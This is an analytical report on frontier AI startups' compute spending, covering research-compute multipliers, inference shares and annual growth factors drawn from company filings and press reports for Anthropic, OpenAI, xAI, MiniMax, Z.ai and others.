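The table assumes that the $100 million covers all the final runs of the year. If it covers only the flagship, and the startup's smaller releases cost as much relative to the flagship as OpenAI's did, every figure in the table rises by nearly a quarter.

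MiniMax's low multiplier is the least certain of the three. Denain and Wu attribute about 40% of its final-run spending to one video model, Hailuo 02, which they estimate at $18 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's final-run share falls to 12.2%, almost the same as Z.ai's. Denain and Wu note that this figure is too low because they could remove Hailuo's final runs from the calculation but not the research behind them.

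The sources also disagree about the period MiniMax's research compute spending covers. Denain and Wu give $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, but Epoch AI's separate table of company costs gives $142 million for the last nine of those months. Unless MiniMax spent almost nothing in late 2024, one of these periods is wrong. If the money covers nine months, a full year at that rate would cost $189 million, and the multiplier would be about 6.

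Z.ai's multiplier could be too low as well, since its disclosed figure covers only the compute it bought from other companies, not research on its own machines. DeepSeek got about 35% utilisation, the top of Denain and Wu's range, on the same type of chip they assumed. If MiniMax and Z.ai did equally well, their final runs cost less than estimated and their multipliers were higher. Most of these corrections would raise the multipliers, so 4 looks more like a floor than a typical value.

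These are shares of spending, and shares of FLOP would look different. A dollar spent on experiments usually buys less computation than a dollar spent on a final run, because chips sit idle between experiments and jobs crash and need debugging. A regulator estimating a company's total FLOP should therefore use a smaller multiplier than an investor estimating its compute bill.

### Compute in the whole budget

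Compute made up between 57% and 70% of total spending at MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic's 70% is the least certain, because Epoch AI had to estimate it from reports in The Information. A projected loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion implies $9.7 billion of expenses. The same reports put spending on model training at $4.1 billion and gross margin at 40%, so the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, was spent on delivering the service. Epoch AI counted all of that $2.7 billion as inference compute. If some of it paid for customer support or other non-compute costs, which is possible, compute's share was a little under 70%.

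All three totals include stock-based pay, which requires no cash, and exclude interest and paper losses on financial liabilities. Using a company's headline net loss instead can give a very different share.

Anthropic's later accounts show a similar pattern at a much larger scale. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports from the company's amended filing that it spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure and $1.711 billion on staff in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million imply total costs of about $17.6 billion, so compute was 56% of the total. Because $1.1 billion of the staff costs was paid in shares, Anthropic spent about sixteen times as much cash on compute as on staff.

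### How the mix changes as customers arrive

A startup with no product spends its whole compute budget on research. Once it has customers, it also pays for inference, which grows with usage. A simple model of the yearly bill is

compute bill = m × F + s × R,

where F is the yearly cost of final runs, m is the multiplier, R is revenue, and s is the inference compute needed for each dollar of revenue. With F at $100 million, m at 8 and s at 0.5, a startup with no revenue pays $800 million. At $100 million of revenue it pays $850 million, and inference is still only 6% of the bill. At $1 billion it pays $1.3 billion, and inference is 38%.

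| | Revenue, US$ million | Research as share of compute | Inference compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 27 | 95% | $0.33 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 53 | 79% | $0.72 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 3,700 | 74% | $0.49 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,500 | 60% | $0.60 |

Companies with more revenue used a smaller share of their compute for research. OpenAI's row probably understates its inference compute, because it leaves out what Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in Microsoft's own products.

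Anthropic's 2026 figures are a good reason not to assume from this pattern that inference will eventually take up most of the budget. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, and less than a third of that went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That share was down from about 40% in 2025, even though revenue in the second quarter alone was $11.6 billion, more than twice the revenue for all of 2025.

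Serving costs fell sharply relative to revenue. Less than $3 billion of inference compute supported more than $11.6 billion of sales, which puts s below 0.26. At the same time, Anthropic used its growing income to buy more research compute. Some of the fall in s may come from the difference between Epoch AI's rough 2025 calculation and the company's own accounts, but that probably doesn't explain all of a drop from 0.60 to below 0.26.

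So a forecaster should estimate research and inference compute separately. Inference depends on customer demand, while research depends on how much the company is able and willing to spend on better models. If both grow at the same rate, their shares of the compute budget stay the same.

### What Anthropic has published about its research compute

Companies rarely say how they divide their research compute. Anthropic released part of this information in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed compute allocation as one of three things AI companies should report publicly. The company reasoned that compute is among the inputs to AI research that outsiders can most easily verify, so it could matter in any future agreement to slow development (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor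 the speed of AI development*).

From 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research, according to company figures reported by IT之家. The share was about 12% when counting only research work done by AI systems. Anthropic considers these figures conservative because they leave out work that improves both safety and capabilities, and the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content). It also notes that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so its share of compute doesn't equal its share of research effort.

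For a startup with $800 million of research compute, 6% would be $48 million a year, about half the $100 million it spends on final runs. This is a rough guide at best, because it extrapolates from one week at one company that puts unusual emphasis on safety. The disclosure also doesn't separate experiments from final runs, the split that would most help forecast a budget.

### Do followers need a smaller multiplier?

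There is a good theoretical case that final runs take a larger share of a follower's research compute than of a leader's, since a follower can skip many of the experiments that a leader has to run. It can read the leader's papers, hear rumours, study how the leader's models behave, or train on their output (distillation). Sometimes it is enough to know that something is possible.

MiniMax fits the theory, since it had the highest share of the three companies and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. Z.ai fits less well, because its share was close to OpenAI's even though it also trailed the American leaders. Denain and Wu conclude that the evidence is too thin to settle the matter, and their error ranges support that conclusion. With the Hailuo models left out, the 90% range for MiniMax's share is 6.4% to 23.5%, which includes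 the central estimates for all three companies.

MiniMax's multiplier could also be low for reasons other than learning from others. A company with $141 million for research compute may be unable to afford many experiments once it has paid for the models it needs to sell. The multiplier also depends on what a company releases. The compute used to train a mid-sized model counts toward final runs if the company releases the model and toward experiments if it doesn't.

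The three companies' figures cover different twelve-month periods between January 2024 and September 2025, and the multiplier may change even within a period that short. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5 had, while the company's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If OpenAI's final runs cost no more in total in 2025 than in 2024, its multiplier rose from about 10 to at least 19.

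A startup that plans to follow other labs can reasonably budget for a multiplier of 6 to 8, which assumes it will learn something from them but doesn't rely on MiniMax's figure. A startup that plans to lead should start from 10 and treat it as more likely to be too low than too high.

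## How fast spending rose at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

A multiplier converts the cost of final runs into a compute bill for one year. Forecasting later years also requires a growth factor, and the three startups that reached the frontier are a natural source for one. Anthropic's compute expense has roughly quadrupled each year since 2023. OpenAI's has recently been tripling each year, though its average growth since 2017 is slower. xAI buys many of its chips, so comparing its spending with the other two requires converting it into an equivalent rental cost.

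The table gives yearly compute expense in billions of dollars. Each heading shows the year the company first got funding, and the numbers in brackets are the years since then. A dash marks a year with no comparable figure.

| | OpenAI (2015) | Anthropic (2021) | xAI (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.03 (year 2) | – | – |
| 2023 | – | 0.43 (year 2) | – |
| 2024 | 6.8 (year 9) | about 2.4 (year 3) | – |
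| 2025 | about 16 (year 10) | 7.3 (year 4) | very roughly 4 (year 2) |
| 2026 | 50, expected in May (year 11) | 29–36, projected (year 5) | – |

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic has the best spending data of the three because it had to publish accounts to list its shares. It spent $433 million on compute in 2023, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In 2025 it spent $7.33 billion, three times the 2024 total, according to Dina (2026) in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, which relays a Reuters report on a draft of the listing document. That implies about $2.4 billion in 2024. If "three times" was rounded from a multiple between 2.8 and 3.2, 2024 spending was $2.3 to $2.6 billion, a range that includes the $2.5 billion the press had reported earlier.

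Using leaked projections, Epoch AI had estimated Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $6.8 billion, only 7% below the figure in the draft. Its estimate of total expenses was much further off, at $9.7 billion against the draft's $12.65 billion. Compute was therefore 58% of Anthropic's spending that year rather than the 70% Epoch AI calculated. That is much closer to the shares at MiniMax (57%) and Z.ai (62%).

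Anthropic's quarterly compute spending can be estimated by subtracting cumulative totals. *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, reports compute spending of $4.381 billion for the first nine months of 2025 and $18.808 billion for the same months of 2026. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives $2.334 billion and $8.945 billion for the first halves of those years. *AI*, a newsletter post about the filing by Parekh (2026), reports revenue of $376 million for the first quarter of 2025 and $2.51 of compute spending per dollar of revenue, which implies compute spending of about $0.94 billion.

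| Quarter | Compute expense, US$ billion | Growth on previous quarter | Growth on a year earlier | Revenue, US$ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.94 | | | 0.38 |
| Q2 2025 | 1.39 | 1.47 | | 0.79 |
| Q3 2025 | 2.05 | 1.47 | | 1.38 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.95 | 1.44 | | 2.04 |
| Q1 2026 | 3.39 | 1.15 | 3.6 | 4.73 |
| Q2 2026 | 5.56 | 1.64 | 4.0 | 11.56 |
| Q3 2026 | 9.86 | 1.78 | 4.8 | 16.96 |

Parekh independently reports that compute costs in the second quarter of 2026 were four times as high as a year earlier (up 300%), which is exactly the ratio between the table's figures for those quarters.

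### Where the factor of 4 comes from

Epoch AI's headline growth factor for Anthropic is 4 a year. Two simple calculations from the accounts land close to it. The first uses full years only:

√(7.33 ÷ 0.433) = 4.1

The second uses the latest quarter. Four times $9.86 billion is $39.5 billion, which is 91 times the 2023 total. The middle of 2023 and the middle of the third quarter of 2026 are 3.12 years apart, so the growth factor is

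91^(1/3.12) = 4.2

The estimated annual growth factor depends on the dates used. Subtracting 2023 from 2026 gives three years and a factor of 4.5, while counting from the end of 2023 to the end of September 2026 gives a factor of 5.2. Small differences in the annual factor compound. Over five years, a factor of 4.2 multiplies a budget by 1,300, and a factor of 5.2 multiplies it by 3,800.

The same mistake is easy to make with more recent figures. Anthropic's annualised $39.5 billion is 5.4 times its 2025 total, but the midpoints of the two periods are more than a year apart. Correcting for that gives growth of 4.5 times per year.

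The average also conceals uneven years. Anthropic's spending grew by a factor of about 5.6 in 2024 and only 3.0 in 2025.

### Growth within 2026

For part of 2026, spending grew much faster than fourfold a year. Anthropic's compute expense rose 2.9-fold between the first quarter and the third, a pace that would multiply it by more than 8 in a year. From the second quarter to the third, it rose 1.78-fold, equivalent to 9.9-fold a year. If that last pace continued, Anthropic's annual rate of spending would reach about $390 billion by the third quarter of 2027 and an absurd $3.9 trillion by the third quarter of 2028.

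In the first quarter, Anthropic's revenue more than doubled, while its compute expense rose by only 15%. The company says it has operated with less compute than it needed, according to FutureSearch's *Anthropic Revenue, ARR and Valuation Forecast, 2026 to 2027* (2026), so some of the later growth in compute spending was probably to meet existing demand.

Price explains more of the jump. The costly short-term compute, at $5.0 billion, made up about half of the third-quarter bill. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the premium it paid over its long contracts. If the premium was 50%, the same computing would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, and the whole bill would have been $8.2 billion. That is 1.48 times the second-quarter bill, almost exactly the pace of growth in 2025. If the premium was 100%, the bill would have been 1.33 times the second quarter's. Both calculations assume that the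 second-quarter bill included no short-term compute. If it did include some, price explains less of the jump.

A premium of half or more is plausible. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), citing the listing document of SpaceX, xAI's owner, reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for Colossus, an xAI data centre with over 220,000 chips. At 730 hours a month, that is up to $7.80 per chip-hour, while a one-year contract for Nvidia's Blackwell chips seemed to cost about $4.50 per chip-hour in late 2026. The comparison is loose because the payment may cover chips beyond those 220,000.

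Dina reports that Anthropic plans to replace the short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated data centres open. A forecaster should therefore treat some of the 2026 jump as temporary.

Anthropic's compute expense will keep rising for now. FutureSearch estimates that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month for xAI's capacity once all of it has arrived in December. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic's entire compute expense in the third quarter. If fourth-quarter expense equals the third quarter's, the total for 2026 will be $28.7 billion. If it grows by another factor of 1.78, the total will be $36.3 billion. The growth factor for the full year should therefore be between 3.9 and 5.0, and the new xAI capacity makes the upper half of that range more likely.

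### OpenAI

OpenAI's series is longer but much weaker, because its first and last figures, $30 million for 2017 and $50 billion for 2026, both come from Brockman's testimony. Sina's *OpenAI总裁：今年预计在算力上花费500亿美元* (2026), a Chinese account of the hearing, reports the same figures, but this only confirms what Brockman told the court.

The 2017 figure looks too high. OpenAI was a non-profit then, and its public tax return for that year lists $7.9 million for cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses. Brockman's $30 million is close to what the whole organisation spent. He may have valued discounted computing at its full price, or may have been thinking of the total budget, but the testimony isn't enough to tell.

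The discrepancy has a small effect on the long-run average growth rate because it is spread over nine years. Starting from $7.9 million instead of $30 million, an almost fourfold difference, raises the growth factor from 2.3 to 2.6 a year, or by about 15%.

Only rough figures exist for the years between. Reported cloud spending grew by a factor of 2.4 from $6.8 billion in 2024, which gives about $16 billion for 2025. OpenAI's audited accounts provide a partial check. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports 2025 costs of $34 billion on revenue of $13 billion. Close to half of those costs, or up to $17 billion, went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier, according to capefearadvisors. Some of that may not have been for compute, and OpenAI also bought compute elsewhere, so the match with $16 billion could be partly luck. But a compute bill of $8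 billion or $30 billion would be hard to reconcile with the accounts.

| Period | OpenAI's average growth factor |
|---|---|
| 2017 to 2024 | 2.2 |
| 2024 to 2025 | 2.4 |
| 2025 to 2026 (expected) | 3.1 |
| 2017 to 2026 (expected) | 2.3 |

Epoch AI gives OpenAI a factor of 3, which matches the most recent year. The long-run factor of 2.3 is lower because it includes OpenAI's years as a research laboratory with few customers. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, brought OpenAI hundreds of millions of users, which gave it a reason and the means to buy far more compute. A startup that plans to sell its models from the start is more like the later OpenAI, so 3 is the better guide.

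The 3 is also the less certain of the two numbers because it depends heavily on the $50 billion, which was a plan when Brockman gave it. If OpenAI spends $40 billion instead, growth in 2026 falls from 3.1 to about 2.5, while the average since 2017 falls only from 2.3 to 2.2.

A change in accounting could have a similar effect. If the $50 billion includes the compute that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models and the 2025 figure doesn't, like-for-like growth is a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 after applying Epoch AI's adjustment of 10–25%.

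### xAI and the difference between buying and renting

xAI can't simply go in the same column as the other two. It built its own data centres, and a company that buys chips pays for them years before it has finished using them.

Suppose two startups each use 10,000 chips in their first year, 40,000 in their second, and 160,000 in their third and fourth. One rents its chips for $2 an hour each. The other buys its chips for $35,000 each, including a share of the server and network, and spends $2,500 a year per chip on power and housing. The buyer spreads the purchase price over five years in its accounts, so it records an expense of $7,000 a year per chip plus the running costs.

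| Year | Chips in use | Renter's bill | Buyer's cash spending | Buyer's expense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | $175 million | $375 million | $95 million |
| 2 | 40,000 | $701 million | $1,150 million | $380 million |
| 3 | 160,000 | $2,803 million | $4,600 million | $1,520 million |
| 4 | 160,000 | $2,803 million | $400 million | $1,520 million |

Over four years the two companies pay out almost the same amount, about $6.5 billion. In the third year, the buyer appears to spend 64% more than the renter. In the fourth, it appears to have nearly stopped spending, though both companies use as many chips as before. The buyer's expense tracks the renter's bill but is only about half as large. Comparing xAI's capital spending with Anthropic's compute expense would therefore overstate xAI's budget while it is building and understate it afterwards.

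A fairer comparison uses what xAI's chips would have cost to rent. At $2 an hour, the 220,000 chips in Colossus would cost $3.9 billion a year. A second estimate starts from Grok 4, whose final run cost about $490 million in 2025. Other companies' research compute cost 4 to 10 times as much as their final runs, which would imply $2–5 billion for xAI. The two estimates agree reasonably well, so $4 billion is a fair central figure for 2025, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* is consistent with this figure, ranking xAI as probably fifth in compute at the end of that year, behind OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic.

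No similar estimate works for 2026, because xAI began renting out its chips. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for Colossus, or $15 billion a year, which is nearly four times what the same chips would cost to rent at $2 an hour. At $30,000 per chip, the Colossus chips would have cost $6.6 billion to buy. Even if they cost twice as much, Anthropic's rent would cover the purchase in less than a year. SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, reported its first profit as a public company in October, and Parekh attributes that profit to the AI business.

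Adding up the industry's spending counts the chips that Anthropic rents from xAI twice, first in xAI's purchases and again in Anthropic's rental costs. xAI's purchases also no longer show how much compute it devotes to its own models. A startup's large rental bill usually reflects a large research budget, but a company that buys many chips can rent out the ones it doesn't need.

### Calendar year matters more than age

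In the second year after its first funding, OpenAI spent at most $30 million, Anthropic spent $433 million, and xAI spent roughly $4 billion, more than a hundred times as much as OpenAI. In calendar year 2025, the three companies' spending differed by a factor of only about four, even though OpenAI was ten years old and xAI was two.

A company's age is a poor predictor of its compute budget. A startup that wants a frontier model has to spend roughly what frontier models cost that year, regardless of its age. If a new startup followed Anthropic's spending curve starting in 2026, it would spend $433 million in 2028, which is less than the estimated cost of Grok 4's final training run in 2025 and too little to stay at the frontier.

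Most startups can't start with spending as high as xAI's, because few founders can raise billions for a company with no product, as Musk did. The sample also has survivorship bias, because all three companies reached the frontier.

OpenAI and Anthropic increased their spending faster once they had many paying customers. xAI funded its early spending growth almost entirely with investors' money, because it built Colossus before it had much to sell.

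### Does growth slow as companies get bigger?

So far, the record doesn't show compute budgets growing more slowly as they get larger. OpenAI's grew faster from $16 billion than it had from $6.8 billion. Anthropic's growth factor fell from 5.6 to 3.0, then rose to between 3.9 and 5.0. Anthropic, the smaller company, did grow faster than OpenAI in 2026, but a comparison of two companies is very little evidence that growth slows with size. Anthropic's revenue had just grown fourteenfold in a year, which seems a better explanation.

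OpenAI's own plans do imply a slowdown. Suppose that both of the totals in Stan's report, February's $600 billion and July's $856 billion, cover 2026 to 2030 and start from $50 billion. The growth factor g then has to satisfy

50 × (1 + g + g² + g³ + g⁴) = total

For $600 billion, g is 1.45, and for $856 billion it is about 1.65, both far below 3. But the plan rose by more than 40% in five months, so the company's projections may lag behind what it ends up spending.

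Anthropic's spending looks set to grow faster in the near future. According to Sacra, commitments of $69.8 billion fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, more than three times the $21.8 billion Anthropic spent in the previous twelve. Further out, revenue may limit spending. Parekh notes that Anthropic expects its revenue growth to slow, possibly by a lot, and the slowdown has already started. Revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, after rising 144% in the second. Compute expense rose 78% in the third quarter, and its share of revenue went from 48% to 58%. A company with plenty of investors' money can let its compute bill grow faster than its sales for a while, but not for five years.

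The supply of chips sets another limit. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. A company whose spending grows fourfold a year while chip prices stay flat will take a growing share of that capacity. If performance per dollar instead improves by the usual 49% a year, the company's compute grows sixfold and its share of the world's capacity rises by 80% a year.

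That can't go on for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds that others use most of the world's AI compute, so there is still some room. A company can grow faster than the world's supply by renting chips that another developer has already bought, as Anthropic did from xAI. But once the leading companies have rented most of what is available, they can't all keep growing faster than the supply of chips. Speeding up production looks difficult too. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so an acceleration would require dramatic economic changes.

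Growth will therefore probably slow, but the companies' past spending doesn't show when. The reasons to expect a slowdown are revenue and chip supply, and a forecaster who only extends the spending curves will miss it.

### How much the choices change the answer

The choice of company, period and definition moves the growth factor from about 2 to about 10. Compounding makes that range enormous.

| Series and period | Growth factor | Multiple over five years |
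|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2017 to 2024 | 2.2 | 50 |
| OpenAI, 2017 to 2026, Brockman's figures | 2.3 | 60 |
| OpenAI, 2017 to 2026, starting from the tax return | 2.6 | 120 |
| Anthropic, 2024 to 2025 | 3.0 | 240 |
| OpenAI, 2025 to 2026 | 3.1 | 290 |
| Anthropic, 2023 to 2025 | 4.1 | 1,200 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 4.8 | 2,500 |
| Anthropic, second to third quarter of 2026, scaled to a year | 9.9 | 95,000 |

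The last row is useless as a forecast because it extrapolates from three months that included a rush to get expensive short-term chips. The 4.8 has the same problem to a lesser degree, and if the short-term premium was 50%, removing it lowers the figure to 4.0.

The OpenAI rows that start in 2017 have the opposite problem, because their averages include a period when the company was a small research group. Measuring growth over two full years avoids both problems fairly well, and gives 4.1 for Anthropic from 2023 to 2025 and 2.7 for OpenAI from 2024 to 2026. For a startup that keeps up with the frontier, 2.7 to 4.1 is a reasonable range for at least the next two or three years.

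Price changes can dominate these numbers in a single quarter, but they matter less over several years. H100 rents fell by about a third from 2023 to 2024 and rose by about 30% in early 2026, so the two changes largely cancel out. For a new startup, first-year spending matters more. Anthropic's $124 million Series A is a rough ceiling on its compute spending in 2021. If the company spent all of it on compute that year, its growth to the low estimate for 2026 would average a factor of 3.0 a year. If it spent $25 million, which is more realistic for a company hiring its first staff, the average would be 4.1. A first year usually includes only a few months of real computing, so a growth factor measured from it will be higher than the company can repeat.

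## What happened to other startups that raised money to build large models

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reached the frontier, so growth factors taken from them reflect only successful startups. Most startups that set out to train large general models did worse. Several gave up within three years, and those that kept going have mostly increased their spending more slowly.

### Which companies count

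The rule for inclusion has to come before the counting, because it is easy to choose cases that give the answer one expects. Here a company counts if it meets four conditions:

- Its founders started it by the end of 2023.
- It raised money from outside investors.
- It planned to train large general models of its own, rather than build products on other companies' models.
- It had raised at least $50 million by the end of 2023.

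Fourteen well-known companies meet the criteria: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the eleven in the table. DeepSeek doesn't, because its money came from its founder's hedge fund. Only the MiniMax and Z.ai rows use audited accounts. The other rows use company announcements and press reports, and a dash means there is no reliable figure.

| Company | First round | Best evidence of compute spending | Position in late 2026 |
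|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 | $9.5 million, 2019 | – | Narrower aim: models for businesses |
| Z.ai | 2019, size unclear | $216 million in 2024, for research alone | Still training large models, behind the leaders |
| Aleph Alpha | €5.3 million, 2020 | – | Narrower aim: left the frontier race in 2024 |
| Cohere | $40 million, 2021 | – | Narrower aim: models for businesses |
| Character.AI | $43 million, by 2022 | – | Bankrupt |
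| Adept | $65 million, 2022 | – | Founders and much of the team went to Amazon in 2024 |
| Inflection | $225 million, 2022 | Planned a cluster worth $390–580 million a year | Founders and most staff went to Microsoft in 2024 |
| MiniMax | About $86 million by the end of 2022 | $167 million in 2024 | Still training large models, behind the leaders |
| Stability AI | $101 million, 2022 | $99 million planned for 2023 | Narrower aim: tools for images, video and audio |
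| Mistral | €105 million, 2023 | – | Still training large models, behind the leaders |
| Moonshot | 2023, size unclear | – | Still training large models, behind the leaders |

None of the eleven startups has a model that matches the best of late 2026. Four are still trying to build large general models, four have settled for something narrower, larger companies absorbed two, and one is bankrupt.

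### MiniMax: twelvefold growth, then 1.5

MiniMax is a Shanghai company that makes language models, a video generator called Hailuo and a companion app called Talkie. Its listing documents are unusually useful to forecasters because they separate the cloud computing it used for training from what it used to serve customers, for every year since 2022.

| US$ million | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
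| Research compute | 4.1 | 47.2 | 140.6 | 190–200 (estimate) |
| Inference compute | 0 | 4.1 | 26.0 | 55 (estimate) |
| Total compute | 4.1 | 51.3 | 166.6 | 245–255 (estimate) |
| Growth factor | | 12.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Revenue | 0 | 3.5 | 30.5 | 79.0 |
| New funding (estimate) | 86 | 339 | 831 | 429 |

The 2025 column is an estimate because the detailed split covers only the first nine months, when MiniMax spent $142.4 million on research compute and $38.0 million on inference compute. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives full-year totals of $252.8 million for research and development and $59.0 million for cost of sales. The upper end of the range assumes that compute's shares of these totals stayed the same in the last quarter. The lower end allows for a jump in stock-based pay late in the year. The growth factor is about 1.5 at both ends.

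The funding row is also an estimate. Each figure is the year's rise in total assets plus that year's adjusted loss, which excludes stock-based pay and paper losses on the investors' shares. This method slightly overestimates funding because it counts unpaid bills as funding, and the 2022 figure includes any money left from 2021.

MiniMax's growth rate also depends on the starting year. From 2022 to 2025, its compute spending grew by a factor of 3.9 a year, almost the same as Anthropic's 4.1 for 2023 to 2025. But in 2022 MiniMax spent more on research staff ($5.5 million) than on compute, and its first text model only came out that April. From 2023 to 2025, its compute spending grew by a factor of 2.2 a year and went from an eighth of Anthropic's to less than a thirtieth.

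MiniMax's compute spending grew more slowly in 2025, even though the company began the year with $881 million in cash, about three and a half times its adjusted loss for the year. Compute spending rose by roughly $83 million, while revenue rose by $48.5 million and selling costs fell by $35.1 million, a combined $83.6 million. The near-exact match is partly luck, but the adjusted loss barely changed, from $244 million to $251 million. MiniMax appears to have held its losses steady before a stock-market listing. The company attributes the slower growth in research spending to improved efficiency, which may also be true.

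In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax bought $58.3 million of cloud services from Alibaba, a shareholder, equal to about a third of its compute bill. It had bought $10.0 million in all of 2024.

MiniMax's Hong Kong listing in January 2026 aimed to raise up to $540 million, according to Caixin's *MiniMax Kicks Off $540 Million Hong Kong IPO Amid AI Gold Rush* (2026). Spending then sped up again. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* reports that MiniMax's revenue for the first half of 2026 rose 283% to $116.6 million while its adjusted loss more than doubled. If the loss in the first half of 2025 was two-thirds of the nine-month figure, total costs grew by a factor of at least 2.4. By June, MiniMax was preparing to raise more money through a second listing, on the Chinese mainland. China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) links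 such listings to the rising cost of computing power and training.

A forecaster who extended the 2024 growth factor would have predicted $540 million for 2025, more than double the actual figure. Applying the 2025 factor to 2026 would probably have produced too low a forecast. For a company this size, a single year's growth factor mostly reflects when the company raised money and what financial results it wanted to report next.

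### Z.ai: research spending slowed and inference took over

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and sells its GLM models mostly to businesses and programmers. Its accounts are in yuan, converted here at 7.2 to the dollar.

| US$ million | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All research and development | 12 | 73 | 305 | 442 |
| Growth factor | | 6.3 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
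| Research compute | about 3 | – | 216 | 285–320 (estimate) |
| Inference compute | 0 | 1.7 | 4.2 | – |
| Net cash from financing | 27 | 342 | 460 | 301 (first half) |

GF Securities (2026), a Chinese broker, reports that Z.ai's research computing fees were about 20 million yuan in 2022 and 1.15 billion yuan ($160 million) in the first half of 2025. Denain and Wu used $216 million for the twelve months to June 2025, but that figure is much more likely to be the total for calendar 2024. If $160 million of it fell in the first half of 2025, only $56 million would be left for the second half of 2024. Computing would then be 30% of Z.ai's research and development spending in that half-year and 72% in the next. If $216 million is the total for 2024, the share for that year is 71%.

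MiniMax's figures also conflict because they cover different periods. It spent $141 million in calendar 2024 and, according to its listing documents, $180 million in the twelve months to September 2025.

These corrections raise MiniMax's multiplier, the ratio of research compute to the cost of final runs, from 4.4 to 5.6. Z.ai's rises from 8.1 to about 11, if compute made up 71% of its research spending in late 2024. For a startup that plans to follow other labs, 8 is therefore a better single guess than 6.

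Z.ai's compute spending may have grown even more slowly in 2025 than the table suggests. Its capital spending fell by 84%, from about $64 million to $10 million. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under Z.ai's legal name, attributes this mainly to a switch from leasing equipment to buying computing as a service, so some of the growth in computing fees replaced leases. Adding capital spending to research compute in both years gives a growth factor of 1.1 or 1.2, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 for the fees alone.

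Unlike MiniMax, Z.ai was running short of cash. It had raised more than $1.1 billion over eight private rounds, including $400 million in June 2024 and $411 million that December, according to Caproasia's *China $119 Billion Hong Kong-Listed Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI*. In the first half of 2025 it used up about $45 million a month. At that rate, the $314 million it held at the end of the year would have lasted seven months, and the Hong Kong listing in January 2026 raised enough for another fourteen. Z.ai also had about $730 million in unused bank credit, so it wasn't close to failing, but it couldn't have tripled its spending without the listing.

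Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that revenue grew fivefold, while research and development spending grew by 34%. The cost of delivering its services grew more than sevenfold, from 95 million yuan to 702 million. Research and delivery costs together grew by a factor of 1.7. Unlike at Anthropic, most of the extra spending went to serving customers.

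A shortage of chips may have limited both companies as much as a shortage of money. The US government put Z.ai on a trade blacklist in January 2025, which restricts its purchases of American technology. Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026) reports that Z.ai and MiniMax both raised prices because demand was strong and computing capacity was limited. Z.ai now runs its models for customers on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips. A growth factor based on a company that can't buy all the chips it wants is probably too low for a startup in California.

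Weak revenue is the other reason for slow growth. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Even so, the followers haven't fallen as far behind as their budgets would suggest. In the first half of 2026, Z.ai spent $317 million on all its research and development, while Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was only six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities. The gap may be wider for other skills.

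### Inflection: the next cluster cost too much

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. The company raised $225 million that year and $1.3 billion in June 2023, from Microsoft, Nvidia and others. Its product was Pi, a free chatbot meant to be friendly and supportive. Inflection announced plans for a cluster of 22,000 H100s, one of the largest of its day. In November 2023 it released Inflection-2, which it had trained on 5,000 H100s with about 10^25 FLOP.

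In March 2024 Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff left Inflection for Microsoft. According to press reports, Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models. Inflection then turned to selling AI to businesses.

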